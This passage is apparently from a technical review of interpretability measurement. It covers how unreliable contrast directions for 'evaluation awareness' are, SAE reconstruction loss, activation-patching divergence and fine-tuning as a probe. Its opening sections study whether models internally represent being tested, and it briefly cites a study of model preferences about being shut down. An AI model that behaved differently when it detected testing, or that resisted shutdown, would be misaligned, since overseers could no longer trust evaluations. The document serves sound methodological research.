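The directions also depended on the wording. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions from the same framing pair, built on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Including the framings' own tokens in the average doesn't explain the gap, because last-token pooling gave similar figures of 0.9835 and 0.3520.

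The first cosine is so high partly because every task has the same two framings around it, so the tasks mostly cancel in the subtraction. The direction from a single task has a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. In Manek's prompts, where the questions vary, the direction from a single item has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full one.

The second cosine is low but not zero. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to something all the pairs share, 39.9% to the test announcement and 31.5% to the ordinary-use text. The shared part could be a representation of being tested, or just the vocabulary that test announcements have in common.

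### How many framings a comparison needs

Noël borrowed the analysis from educational testing, where generalizability theory is used to analyze marks that depend on more than the student. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, describe a clinical exam in which a mark also depends on the examiner, the case and the person playing the patient. Each of these is called a facet. The theory splits the variance of the marks into a component for each facet and each combination, and a large examiner component means that examiners mark inconsistently. In Noël's version, models replace students, framing pairs replace examiners, and scoring items replace exam questions.

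The reliability of a ranking of models is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣₑₛ/(kn)),

which is 0 if the ranking is all error and 1 if it has none. The terms are:

- σ²ₘ, the variance between models after averaging over all possible framings and items. This is what the researcher wants to measure.
- σ²ₘw, the framing-by-model variance. It is large if some framings favour one model and others favour another.
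- σ²ₘᵢ, the same thing for items.
- σ²ᵣₑₛ, the residual variance that the other terms don't explain.
- k and n, the number of framing pairs and of item samples that the researcher averages over.

The formula leaves out the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that effect doesn't change the ranking. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond classical metrics* that such effects count as error only when researchers care about the level of a score, and the theory has a second coefficient for that case.

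Here is an example with invented components: σ²ₘ = 1, σ²ₘw = 40, σ²ₘᵢ = 3 and σ²ᵣₑₛ = 8.

| Framing pairs (k) | Item samples (n) | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 + 40 + 0.75 + 2 = 43.75 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 + 40 + 0.075 + 0.2 = 41.275 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 + 4 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 5.95 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.02 = 2.17 | 0.461 |
| 100 | 40 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.075 + 0.002 = 1.477 | 0.677 |

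The second and third rows both use 40 measurements per model. Using ten times as many items barely helps because the 40 in the denominator doesn't change, while using ten times as many framings reduces it to 4. The last two rows show that adding items helps much only once there are enough framings.

The real components showed much the same pattern. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the reliability of a single framing pair with a single item sample was 0.018. The framing-by-model component was 13.4 times as large as the item-by-model component. Reliability would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.541 with unlimited framings, both well below the usual target of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would be enough if models really differ as much as the published scores do.

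Noël's 36 pairs come from only 12 texts, so they are not 36 independent samples. Treating them as independent gives the full design a reliability of 0.629, but the correct figure is 0.257.

An instrument can detect a real effect and still have low reliability. Rocha and colleagues describe a "reliability paradox" in psychology, in which a task produces a strong effect in nearly everyone and is therefore poor at telling people apart. The same could be true here. When Noël averaged each Qwen2.5 model's score over all the framings, the four averages differed by only 0.023, and models that similar would be hard to rank with any instrument. The OLMo-2 models differed more, accounting for 13.1% of the variance, and the single-pair reliability was 0.263. The 0.8% figure therefore applies only to the four Qwen2.5 models, although reliability was far below 0.80 in every family Noël tested.

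The same problem appears when researchers measure what models write. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used five prompt formats to measure models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, this share rarely exceeded 36.5%. Hung estimated that a study would need about 38 formats to reach a reliability of 0.80. The analysis left out three of the eight models because too many of their answers were unusable, so the result may not apply to models that often refuse such questions.

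Noël found that differences in code caused more variance than differences in wording. Published descriptions of the method leave out details such as which layers count and how to treat blank tokens. Noël wrote 12 versions of the code that all fit these descriptions, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance. At one point, a change in the invisible line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

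### Directions without a meaning

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks gave a probe random labels, and Noël adapted the idea to contrast directions. Manek had released 204 pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer letter. For each pair, Noël randomly chose which activation to subtract from which:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

Permuting the labels leaves the prompts, the model and the scoring unchanged, but the direction no longer points consistently from ordinary use to testing. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the permuted-label directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the permuted-label directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

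A meaningless direction can score well partly because an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7 and the researcher then takes the best of 24 or more layers. Noël checked whether each published score was at least two standard deviations above the permuted-label average. One of the four models passed with the first format, and two different models passed with the second. Manek's released code contains both formats and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers.

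Nguyen and colleagues had also tried random directions, which had an AUROC of 0.517, compared with 0.816 for the direction they were testing. The two findings may not conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues tested a single layer and did not use Noël's rule of counting an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7. Without that rule, random directions with AUROCs above and below 0.5 cancel out in an average.

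The scoring items also make it easy to get a high score. Most of the test items are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary ones are real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" indicated a test, and "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues had checked prompt length (AUROC 0.584) and special characters (0.598), but neither check covers vocabulary. The classifier was trained on the items' own labels, which aren't used to compute a contrast direction, so the two methods' scores aren't fairly comparable. But its result shows that a direction could score well by responding to the multiple-choice format, much as monitoring probes in the textual-evidence study relied on clues in the text.

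In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) fitted a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova then had another model rewrite the chat requests as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

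When Devbunova fitted the probe on both formats for both purposes, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This is an improvement, but it doesn't prove that the new probe detects testing. The informal "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and nothing in them indicated that the model was being tested. The probe could have learned to recognise that collection instead.

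### What happened to the published claims

Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result held up under the one correction Noël could apply. They also reported the score from each model's best layer, and picking the best of many layers inflates the score by chance. Noël estimated this inflation at about 30% of the typical score, but it hardly grew with model size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and model size from +0.600 to +0.561.

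That correction accounts for the choice of layer but not the choice of prompts. A permuted-label test would require running all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues' appendix gives a reason for caution. They ran one model with three chat templates (the standard markers placed around a user's text), and it scored much higher with the default template than with the other two.

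They also left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because scores in that family didn't rise with size, and they suspected that the models had been trained on benchmark questions. Noël points out that such contamination is a property of the model, so it should appear with any framing. But the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones with only 18 of the 36 framing pairs, so this pattern isn't enough to diagnose contamination. Leaving out a family that breaks the trend also makes the trend look more general than it is.

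Manek's main claim was that the best layer in Qwen 2.5 was 96% to 97% of the way through the network in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2% to 3% of the way through in those with 14 and 32 billion. Noël found that many layers scored almost equally well, so which one was best depended on the sample of items. Resampling the items typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. Manek's shift is larger than either, so the claim is unresolved rather than refuted.

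The two groups also released two score files whose rows and columns are swapped relative to the other files. The sign of a published scaling relationship depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël contacted both groups about this, and the paper reports no reply from either.

Noël's paper is a single-author preprint. Its main design covers four models from one family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Noël wrote the framings instead of sampling from ones that researchers use, and 12 framings that were more similar to each other would probably have produced a smaller effect.

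Noël also did not test whether models represent being tested at all. They could, even if this way of measuring it is unreliable. Heidari and colleagues come closer to testing this by adding their direction to a model's activations while it writes. Pushing towards the evaluation side made one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model more often mention being evaluated, which raised its average rating by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction affects what the model writes, but it came from prompts about an AI evaluator, so it may only make the model more likely to bring up evaluation.

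## Replacing activations with reconstructions or patches

Heidari and colleagues changed their model's output by adding one direction to its activations. Other instruments replace an activation entirely, so every later layer computes from the replacement. These instruments are the closest counterparts to a biologist's fusion tag.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one such instrument. It is a small network that describes an activation as a sum of a few features, which are directions that researchers hope will match recognisable concepts. For an activation h, the SAE computes a strength for every feature it has learned, keeps the k strongest and adds them up:

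ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + … + aₖdₖ,

where each d is a feature's direction, each a is its strength, and b is a fixed vector. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h, but a few features rarely reproduce an activation exactly. The difference is the error, e = h − ĥ.

Like a probe, an SAE that computes ĥ on a side branch doesn't change the network's computation. If the SAE is inserted into the network, the next layer receives ĥ instead of h, so every later layer loses the error e = h − ĥ. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation (2.0, 0.4, 0.5) as (1.9, 0, 0.5). The error is (0.1, 0.4, 0), and later layers can no longer use the information in the second number.

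### How "loss recovered" can flatter

Researchers measure the damage by the model's loss, which for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They run the same text through the intact model, the model with the SAE inserted, and the model with the activation set to zero. Then they calculate

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_intact).

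With invented losses of 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the SAE and 10.0 with the activation set to zero, the SAE recovers 6.8 / 7.0, or 97%, of the loss added by zeroing. The loss is still 0.2 higher than the intact model's, which, with natural logarithms, means that the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 18%, since e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. The percentage recovered is high because zeroing the activation nearly destroys the model. If the baseline were a gentler ablation with a loss of 5.0, the same SAE would recover 1.8 / 2.0, or 90%.

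Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against replacing the activations with zeros, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They preferred the compute comparison because even a very poor reconstruction can score well against zeros.

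The damage also depends on where the SAE is placed. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for many layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, found that loss rose more when SAE reconstructions replaced the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, than when they replaced the output of a single attention or MLP layer. (The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately.) The suggested reason is that one layer's output is usually a small fraction of the total, so even a large error in it changes the total only slightly.

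More recently, in *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. With all four replaced, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 at best, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 13%.

That figure comes from teacher forcing, a favourable set-up in which each SAE receives the activation from an untouched run. If the last SAE replaces every token position, the layers after it receive only its output, so the 2.398 leaves out any harm done when the layers in between process a reconstruction. In the harder set-up, each SAE receives whatever the earlier replacements have produced, which may be unlike the activations it was trained on (out-of-distribution). Researchers who want to use several SAEs at once need the result from this second set-up.

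To test whether the increases in loss from replacing individual layers add up, Poduval and colleagues subtracted their sum from the increase when the layers were replaced together. If two SAEs raise the loss by 0.1 and 0.2 separately but by 0.25 together, the difference is −0.05. For ordinary SAEs, the difference was well below zero, especially when they kept few features. Replacing the layers together therefore did less harm than the sum of the single-layer increases, so single-layer tests cannot be used to reliably estimate the joint increase.

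Their own SAEs use a linear formula to predict a layer's activation from an earlier layer, then describe only what the formula missed. They reproduced 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance in the activations, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. Yet the model's loss under teacher forcing was lower with them at every setting. The harm therefore depends on whether the network uses what was lost, as well as on the size of the error.

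### Adding the error back

Researchers can restore the original computation by saving e and adding it to the reconstruction. Since ĥ + e = h, the next layer receives the original activation, apart from rounding. They can then alter one feature and leave everything else in place. If they change a feature's strength from a to a′, the next layer receives

h + (a′ − a)d.

This is the same operation as steering. The direction and starting strength come from the SAE, but its reconstruction errors no longer degrade the model's performance.

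Adding the error e back restores the original loss for any SAE, so the restored loss is no evidence that the SAE is good. For an SAE that always returned zeros, e would equal h, and adding it back would restore the loss without using any features. The features also don't explain what the network does with the information in e. If a model relied on e for some task, a researcher who altered only the features could wrongly conclude that the layer played no part in that task.

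*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the reconstruction error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activation and a part that it can't, then added each back separately at layer 20 of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more for its size. Both parts therefore contain something the model uses.

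### Patches and averages that the model never produces

Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
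3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling the location.

Ablation replaces the activation with zeros or with an average over many inputs, to see what the model loses without it.

A patch that replaces a component's whole activation at least uses values the model once produced, though perhaps never alongside the rest of the current run. An average of activations, however, may be one the model never produces. For example, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network that assigns an activation to class A if its score is above zero. Inputs from class A produce only two activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. With the same weights, their average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) scores 0, so the network would not assign it to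 class A.

Replacing only some of an activation's numbers causes a similar problem. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A patch that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that some patch of this kind must leave the set of natural activations unless that set already contains every combination of the individual values. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes meets this condition. The proof doesn't show how often an ordinary patch leaves the set, or how far outside it lands.

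They therefore measured the distance for three methods on models from the Llama family:

- adding a contrast direction, tested on 100 texts at four token positions;
- replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, tested on 2,000 activations from one layer;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or group of directions so that patching along it changes the output as intended, tested on 1,000 activations.

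Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the vectors in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Two sets of natural activations also differ somewhat, so they compared the distance between altered and natural activations with the distance between two natural sets. The altered activations were farther away with all three methods. They caution that this doesn't make the methods, or conclusions drawn from them, wrong.

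### When the divergence does harm

Grant and colleagues use "divergence" for a departure from natural activations, and call it harmless if it can't affect the researcher's claim. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers. Changing (3, 1) to (5, −1) may produce a pair that never occurs naturally, but the sum is still 4. A layer's null space is the set of directions in which changes don't affect its output. A change within it, like this one, is harmless to claims about the output, but could mislead a researcher studying how each number contributes to the sum.

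The harmful kind, which they call pernicious, can make a patch succeed for the wrong reason. In their small network, class B inputs produce the activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both of which score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so the network switches to class A. The whole score comes from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input from either class, even though the switch makes it look as if the researcher has found how the network represents the class.

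As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. The score fell to 0, which they take as confirmation that the divergence had caused the switch. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average from the earlier example, which the network never produces either. The silent unit is better evidence that the divergence caused the switch, and researchers can look for such units in a real model by recording which ones become active only during an intervention.

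A harmful divergence can also leave the output unchanged in one context but change it in another. They added a third class to the network and a number representing context. When that number was below 0.75, the altered activation still gave class A. Between 0.75 and 1, it gave the third class, although the context alone would not have. No experiment can cover every context, so they recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

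### A dispute over patching one direction

Makelov and colleagues had described a related problem two years earlier. When researchers patch a single direction v of length 1, they leave the rest of the activation alone. If h is the activation in the current run and h′ the one in the other run, the patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

The dot product measures how far apart the two activations are along v, and the patch moves h along v by that amount. This is a problem when v combines a direction that varies but has no effect with one that never varies but would have an effect if it did.

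The paper's example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. The first hidden value is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, because it is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

Patching h = (1, 0, 1) from h′ = (5, 0, 5) along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two numbers and leaves out the third, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what replacing the input would give, although the patch didn't change the third number, which carries the input. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected first number made the dormant second number nonzero.

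Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They used DAS to find two directions for the repeated name's position, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. The MLP's final matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected.

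They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% would remove the preference on average, and a larger reduction would reverse it. The last column shows how often the model switched to the wrong name.

| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
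| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests, although its connected part is only approximated from three attention heads that use the information.

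They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect therefore doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. This might explain why editing a fact in a model's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store it.

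Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as discoveries about the network. Natural activations vary in disconnected directions too, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part.

To show this, they used the copying network and the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is faithful. It splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching along the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the faithful direction.

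This result depends on the vector's length. The connected part has a length of about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would strengthen their case, but with the rescaled vector, the formula gives an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. The copying network has only one output, so the connected parts of both directions lie along the same line, and the network can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so it doesn't have this problem.

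Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the MLP switched 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also note that if a model's probability for the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a reduction of about 50% with no change in the model's answers. This is true, but GPT-2 typically gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and a 46.7% reduction would bring this down to roughly 6 times. Makelov and colleagues add that several components contribute to the answer, so three contributions of this size would be enough to switch it.

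In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may have produced a direction that only returns one particular answer and probably wouldn't work on other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the names task, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

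The two groups' measurements agree closely. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, patching switched the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the name's position, and they traced most of that information to the attention part of layer 8.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe the direction in the MLP. It might belong to a pair of signals that normally cancel out, in which case patching one of them would reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, and that rotating the axes of the copying network makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. They think cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the random-weights result supports them. A successful patch along one direction is weak evidence of how the model works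 on ordinary inputs if patching the whole component does nothing.

### Controls for a replaced activation

The simplest control is an identity insertion, which replaces an activation with a copy of itself using the same code as the real experiment. The output should match the untouched model's, apart from small numerical noise that recording code can introduce. If it doesn't, the code may be writing to the wrong layer or token position. For patching, this control means using the same text for both runs, so h′ − h is zero. For an SAE, it means adding the reconstruction error back to the SAE's output. Gao and colleagues use the same baseline when they report the loss with an SAE minus the loss with a perfect autoencoder. An identity insertion can't detect harm from an unnatural replacement, because it leaves the activation unchanged.

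A random change of the same size tests whether the direction of a change matters or only its size. For an SAE, the researcher subtracts a random vector r, as long as the SAE's error e, from the activation h. If r raises the loss as much as e does, the damage may come simply from moving the activation that far. If e raises the loss more, the SAE is losing something the network particularly needs. If e raises it less, the SAE's errors fall mostly in directions where the network is less sensitive.

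Directions of the same length can still differ in how much they influence the output. In GPT-2's MLP, a random direction of length 1 typically has a connected part of length 0.5, while the DAS direction's connected part had a length of about 0.75. The random control would therefore be too weak, regardless of what the DAS direction means. A fairer control would match the size of the change in the MLP's output.

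The amount of noise also affects what an experiment measures. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, added random noise to the activations of image classifiers. With a little noise, the result depended on the image. The network still recognised a typical picture of a horse but began to label an unusual one "bird" or "airplane". With a lot of noise, its outputs reflected only its general biases, whatever the image. A random control much larger than the real intervention could therefore measure those biases instead of the effect of a random change of comparable size.

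The third control is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones and compare this with the distance between two sets of natural activations. A large distance may be harmless, so Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural activations nearest to the altered one, estimating the directions in which these neighbors vary, and isolating the part of the altered activation that lies outside those directions. If that part doesn't affect the output, the divergence is probably harmless, although it might still matter in another context.

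Researchers can also reduce the distance between patched and natural activations while training the intervention. Grant and colleagues added a training target to DAS: the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch should produce. On a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the distance without making the patches less accurate, as long as the added target had a small weight. On artificial data, training on the target alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches gave the intended answer at least 99.7% of the time with either method. Smaller distances also correlated with better results on a related task not used in training.

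The target is itself an average, so it could be an activation the model never produces, as in the four-number example. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

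## Fine-tuning a model in order to probe it

A patch or an inserted SAE alters a network only while it is in place. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so every later activation comes from a different network than the one the researcher set out to measure. Researchers still use fine-tuning as a probe, reasoning that a model that adapts easily to a new task had probably already learned something relevant. Internò and colleagues tested this reasoning on networks that predict physical systems whose laws are known.

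### Reading the force on a planet

Their main experiment repeats one by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, who trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was a sequence of positions, and the network learned to predict the next one. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The training data contained no forces, so the question was whether the network had learned anything about gravity, which pulls on a planet with a force

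F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant.

Internò and colleagues tried several ways to recover the force from the network. In one, they froze the network and fitted a linear probe to the activations entering block 9 (the tenth of 12, counting from zero). In another, they fine-tuned all the weights to output the force itself. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true force, and the average percentage error, on 50 test sets whose physical parameters lay outside the training range.

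| Method | Weights changed | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw coordinates | None | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on activations | None | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe refitted for each time step | None | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Nonlinear probe on activations | None | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | Last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 0.05 | 81.5% |

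The 0.05 is an average of results that varied widely, with a reported spread of 0.35. In a separate test on our own solar system, the fine-tuned network's correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9, as if the Sun repelled the planet. The frozen probe also did poorly on this test, with a correlation of about 0.4 for Venus and an error of about 70% for Uranus.

Internò and colleagues picked block 9 because it did best on the same 50 test sets, which gives the frozen probe some advantage, but choosing among a dozen blocks can hardly explain a gap of 0.86.

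### Where the network changed

To locate the damage, they compared each block's weights before and after fine-tuning:

δ = ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖,

where θ and θ′ are the old and new weights and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The change was below 0.02 in blocks 0 to 4 and rose to about 0.10 in blocks 5 to 10.

They also compared the activations, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold a block's original activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, and let Y hold the activations for the same inputs after fine-tuning. Then

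CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The similarity score is 1 if Y is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of X, and 0 if no number in one correlates with any number in the other. The score stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones. Each block works on the output of the blocks before it, so a serious change in an early block would have lowered the score there first. Both measurements therefore indicate that the serious changes start in the deep blocks.

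CKA can be low even when no information has been lost. Suppose a block's activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and fine-tuning divides the first by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. The numerator is 10² + 10² = 200 and the denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is 0.02. A refitted linear probe could still read both numbers as well as before.

Internò and colleagues therefore looked for particular quantities. For each one, they found the neuron that correlated best with it before and after fine-tuning, among the 20% of MLP neurons whose weights had changed most. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the star, but not for mass. They call this erasure, which is too strong a word for a drop of 0.15 in the best single neuron's correlation, because the information may be spread over many neurons. Fitting a new linear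 probe to the fine-tuned network would be a better test. The 0.05 is the score of the fine-tuned network's own output, not of such a probe.

### A high score from a network that had failed

The same procedure produced the opposite error on a simulated supernova. Internò and colleagues took networks trained to predict how a gas evolves and tried to read the gas's total internal energy from them. On the supernova, the networks predicted poorly, and no linear probe on the frozen networks had a correlation much above 0.2, but after full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71. The table compares average errors across their four systems, using the better-predicting networks for the first two gas simulations.

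| System | Frozen linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary orbits | 24.5% | 81.5% |
| Turbulent gas layer | 36.9% | 41.2% |
| Red supergiant star | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Supernova | 140.4% | 18.3% |

Fine-tuning can hide something a network had learned or add something it had not learned. It can also change little, as in the middle two rows. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would judge the supernova network the best of the four.

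The supernova result most likely came from the fine-tuning labels, which gave the network the correct energies to learn from. A researcher could check this by fine-tuning a copy with random initial weights in the same way. If it also reached 0.71, the original training would have contributed nothing.

The frozen probes in these simulations need a better baseline as well. In the turbulent layer, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole area, and pressure is one of the network's four inputs. A linear probe on the raw inputs should therefore do extremely well, but its error was 58.5%, probably because it had a separate weight for every input at each of 128 × 128 points, or 65,536 weights. The probe on the activations used the same weights at every point and added up the results. A raw-input probe that shared weights in this way would need only four. Internò and colleagues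 recovered the formula E ≈ 1.48P from their frozen probe and treat it as a law the network had learned, but it may only show that the network passes its pressure input along.

### What the comparison leaves open

A nonlinear probe on frozen activations can't alter the network, although Internò and colleagues class it as invasive, together with fine-tuning. At worst, the probe can learn part of the task itself. There was little sign of this in the orbital experiment, since the nonlinear probe had a slightly lower correlation than the linear one and a slightly smaller error.

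Last-layer fine-tuning may not belong in the group either. If it updates only the output layer, it leaves every earlier activation unchanged and amounts to a probe at the end of the network. Its lower score could then come from reading a different layer.

They also derive a bound on the linear probe's error:

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a small term for the length of the time step.

Here ε is the network's error at its original prediction task, K measures how sharply the physical quantity curves as the state x changes, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. This upper bound limits the probe's error when ε is small, but a large ε only permits a large probe error. The bound therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the probe fails when the network predicts badly. The paper's own results also show that the two errors are only loosely linked. On the red supergiant, one network had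 a prediction error of 0.04 and a probe error of 92.5%, while another had a higher prediction error of 0.09 but a probe error of only 25.6%.

More seriously, the linear probe and the fine-tuned network learned from different data. The probe was fitted to 10,000 orbital trajectories from the original training range, in which stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass. In the fine-tuning data, every star had exactly the Sun's mass. The drop from 0.91 to 0.05 could therefore come from the narrower data, the weight updates, or both. Fitting the linear probe to the narrow data and fine-tuning on the broad data would separate these explanations.

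Internò and colleagues accept that the narrow data mattered, and say training discarded speed and distance because the data made them unnecessary. But fixing the star's mass doesn't make distance unnecessary, because F still depends on 1/r². A better explanation seems to be that the forces in the data often varied little. Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, and most planets in our solar system have nearly circular orbits. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only about 3%, which keeps its scaled force between roughly 0.94 and 1. A network that ignored distance and always predicted a force of strength 1 would be nearly right, and the forces in Internò and colleagues' fine-tuning data cluster around 1.

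The size of the updates may have contributed. Vafa and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.0005 and found that 0.0002 worked best on validation data. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001, five times that best rate.

But narrow data can't explain everything Vafa and colleagues found. They also fine-tuned on about 9,000 two-body systems with varied star masses, then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The formula that Internò and colleagues present as the product of fine-tuning is the same as the first of these five, so it is poor evidence about the effect of using a single star mass.

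### How a model extrapolates

Vafa and colleagues studied how a model tends to generalise from a few examples, which they call its inductive bias, rather than what a probe can decode. In their inductive bias probe, they fine-tune a model on many small artificial datasets and look for a pattern in how the resulting models extrapolate.

One of their simpler tests uses a line of five positions. The input is a list of moves from position 1, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. They gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They did this for 100 random labellings. A model that generalises by position should treat two sequences alike if they end in the same place, whichever label that place has received. Write m(x) for the fine-tuned model's prediction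 and φ(x) for the true position. The two scores are

respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)

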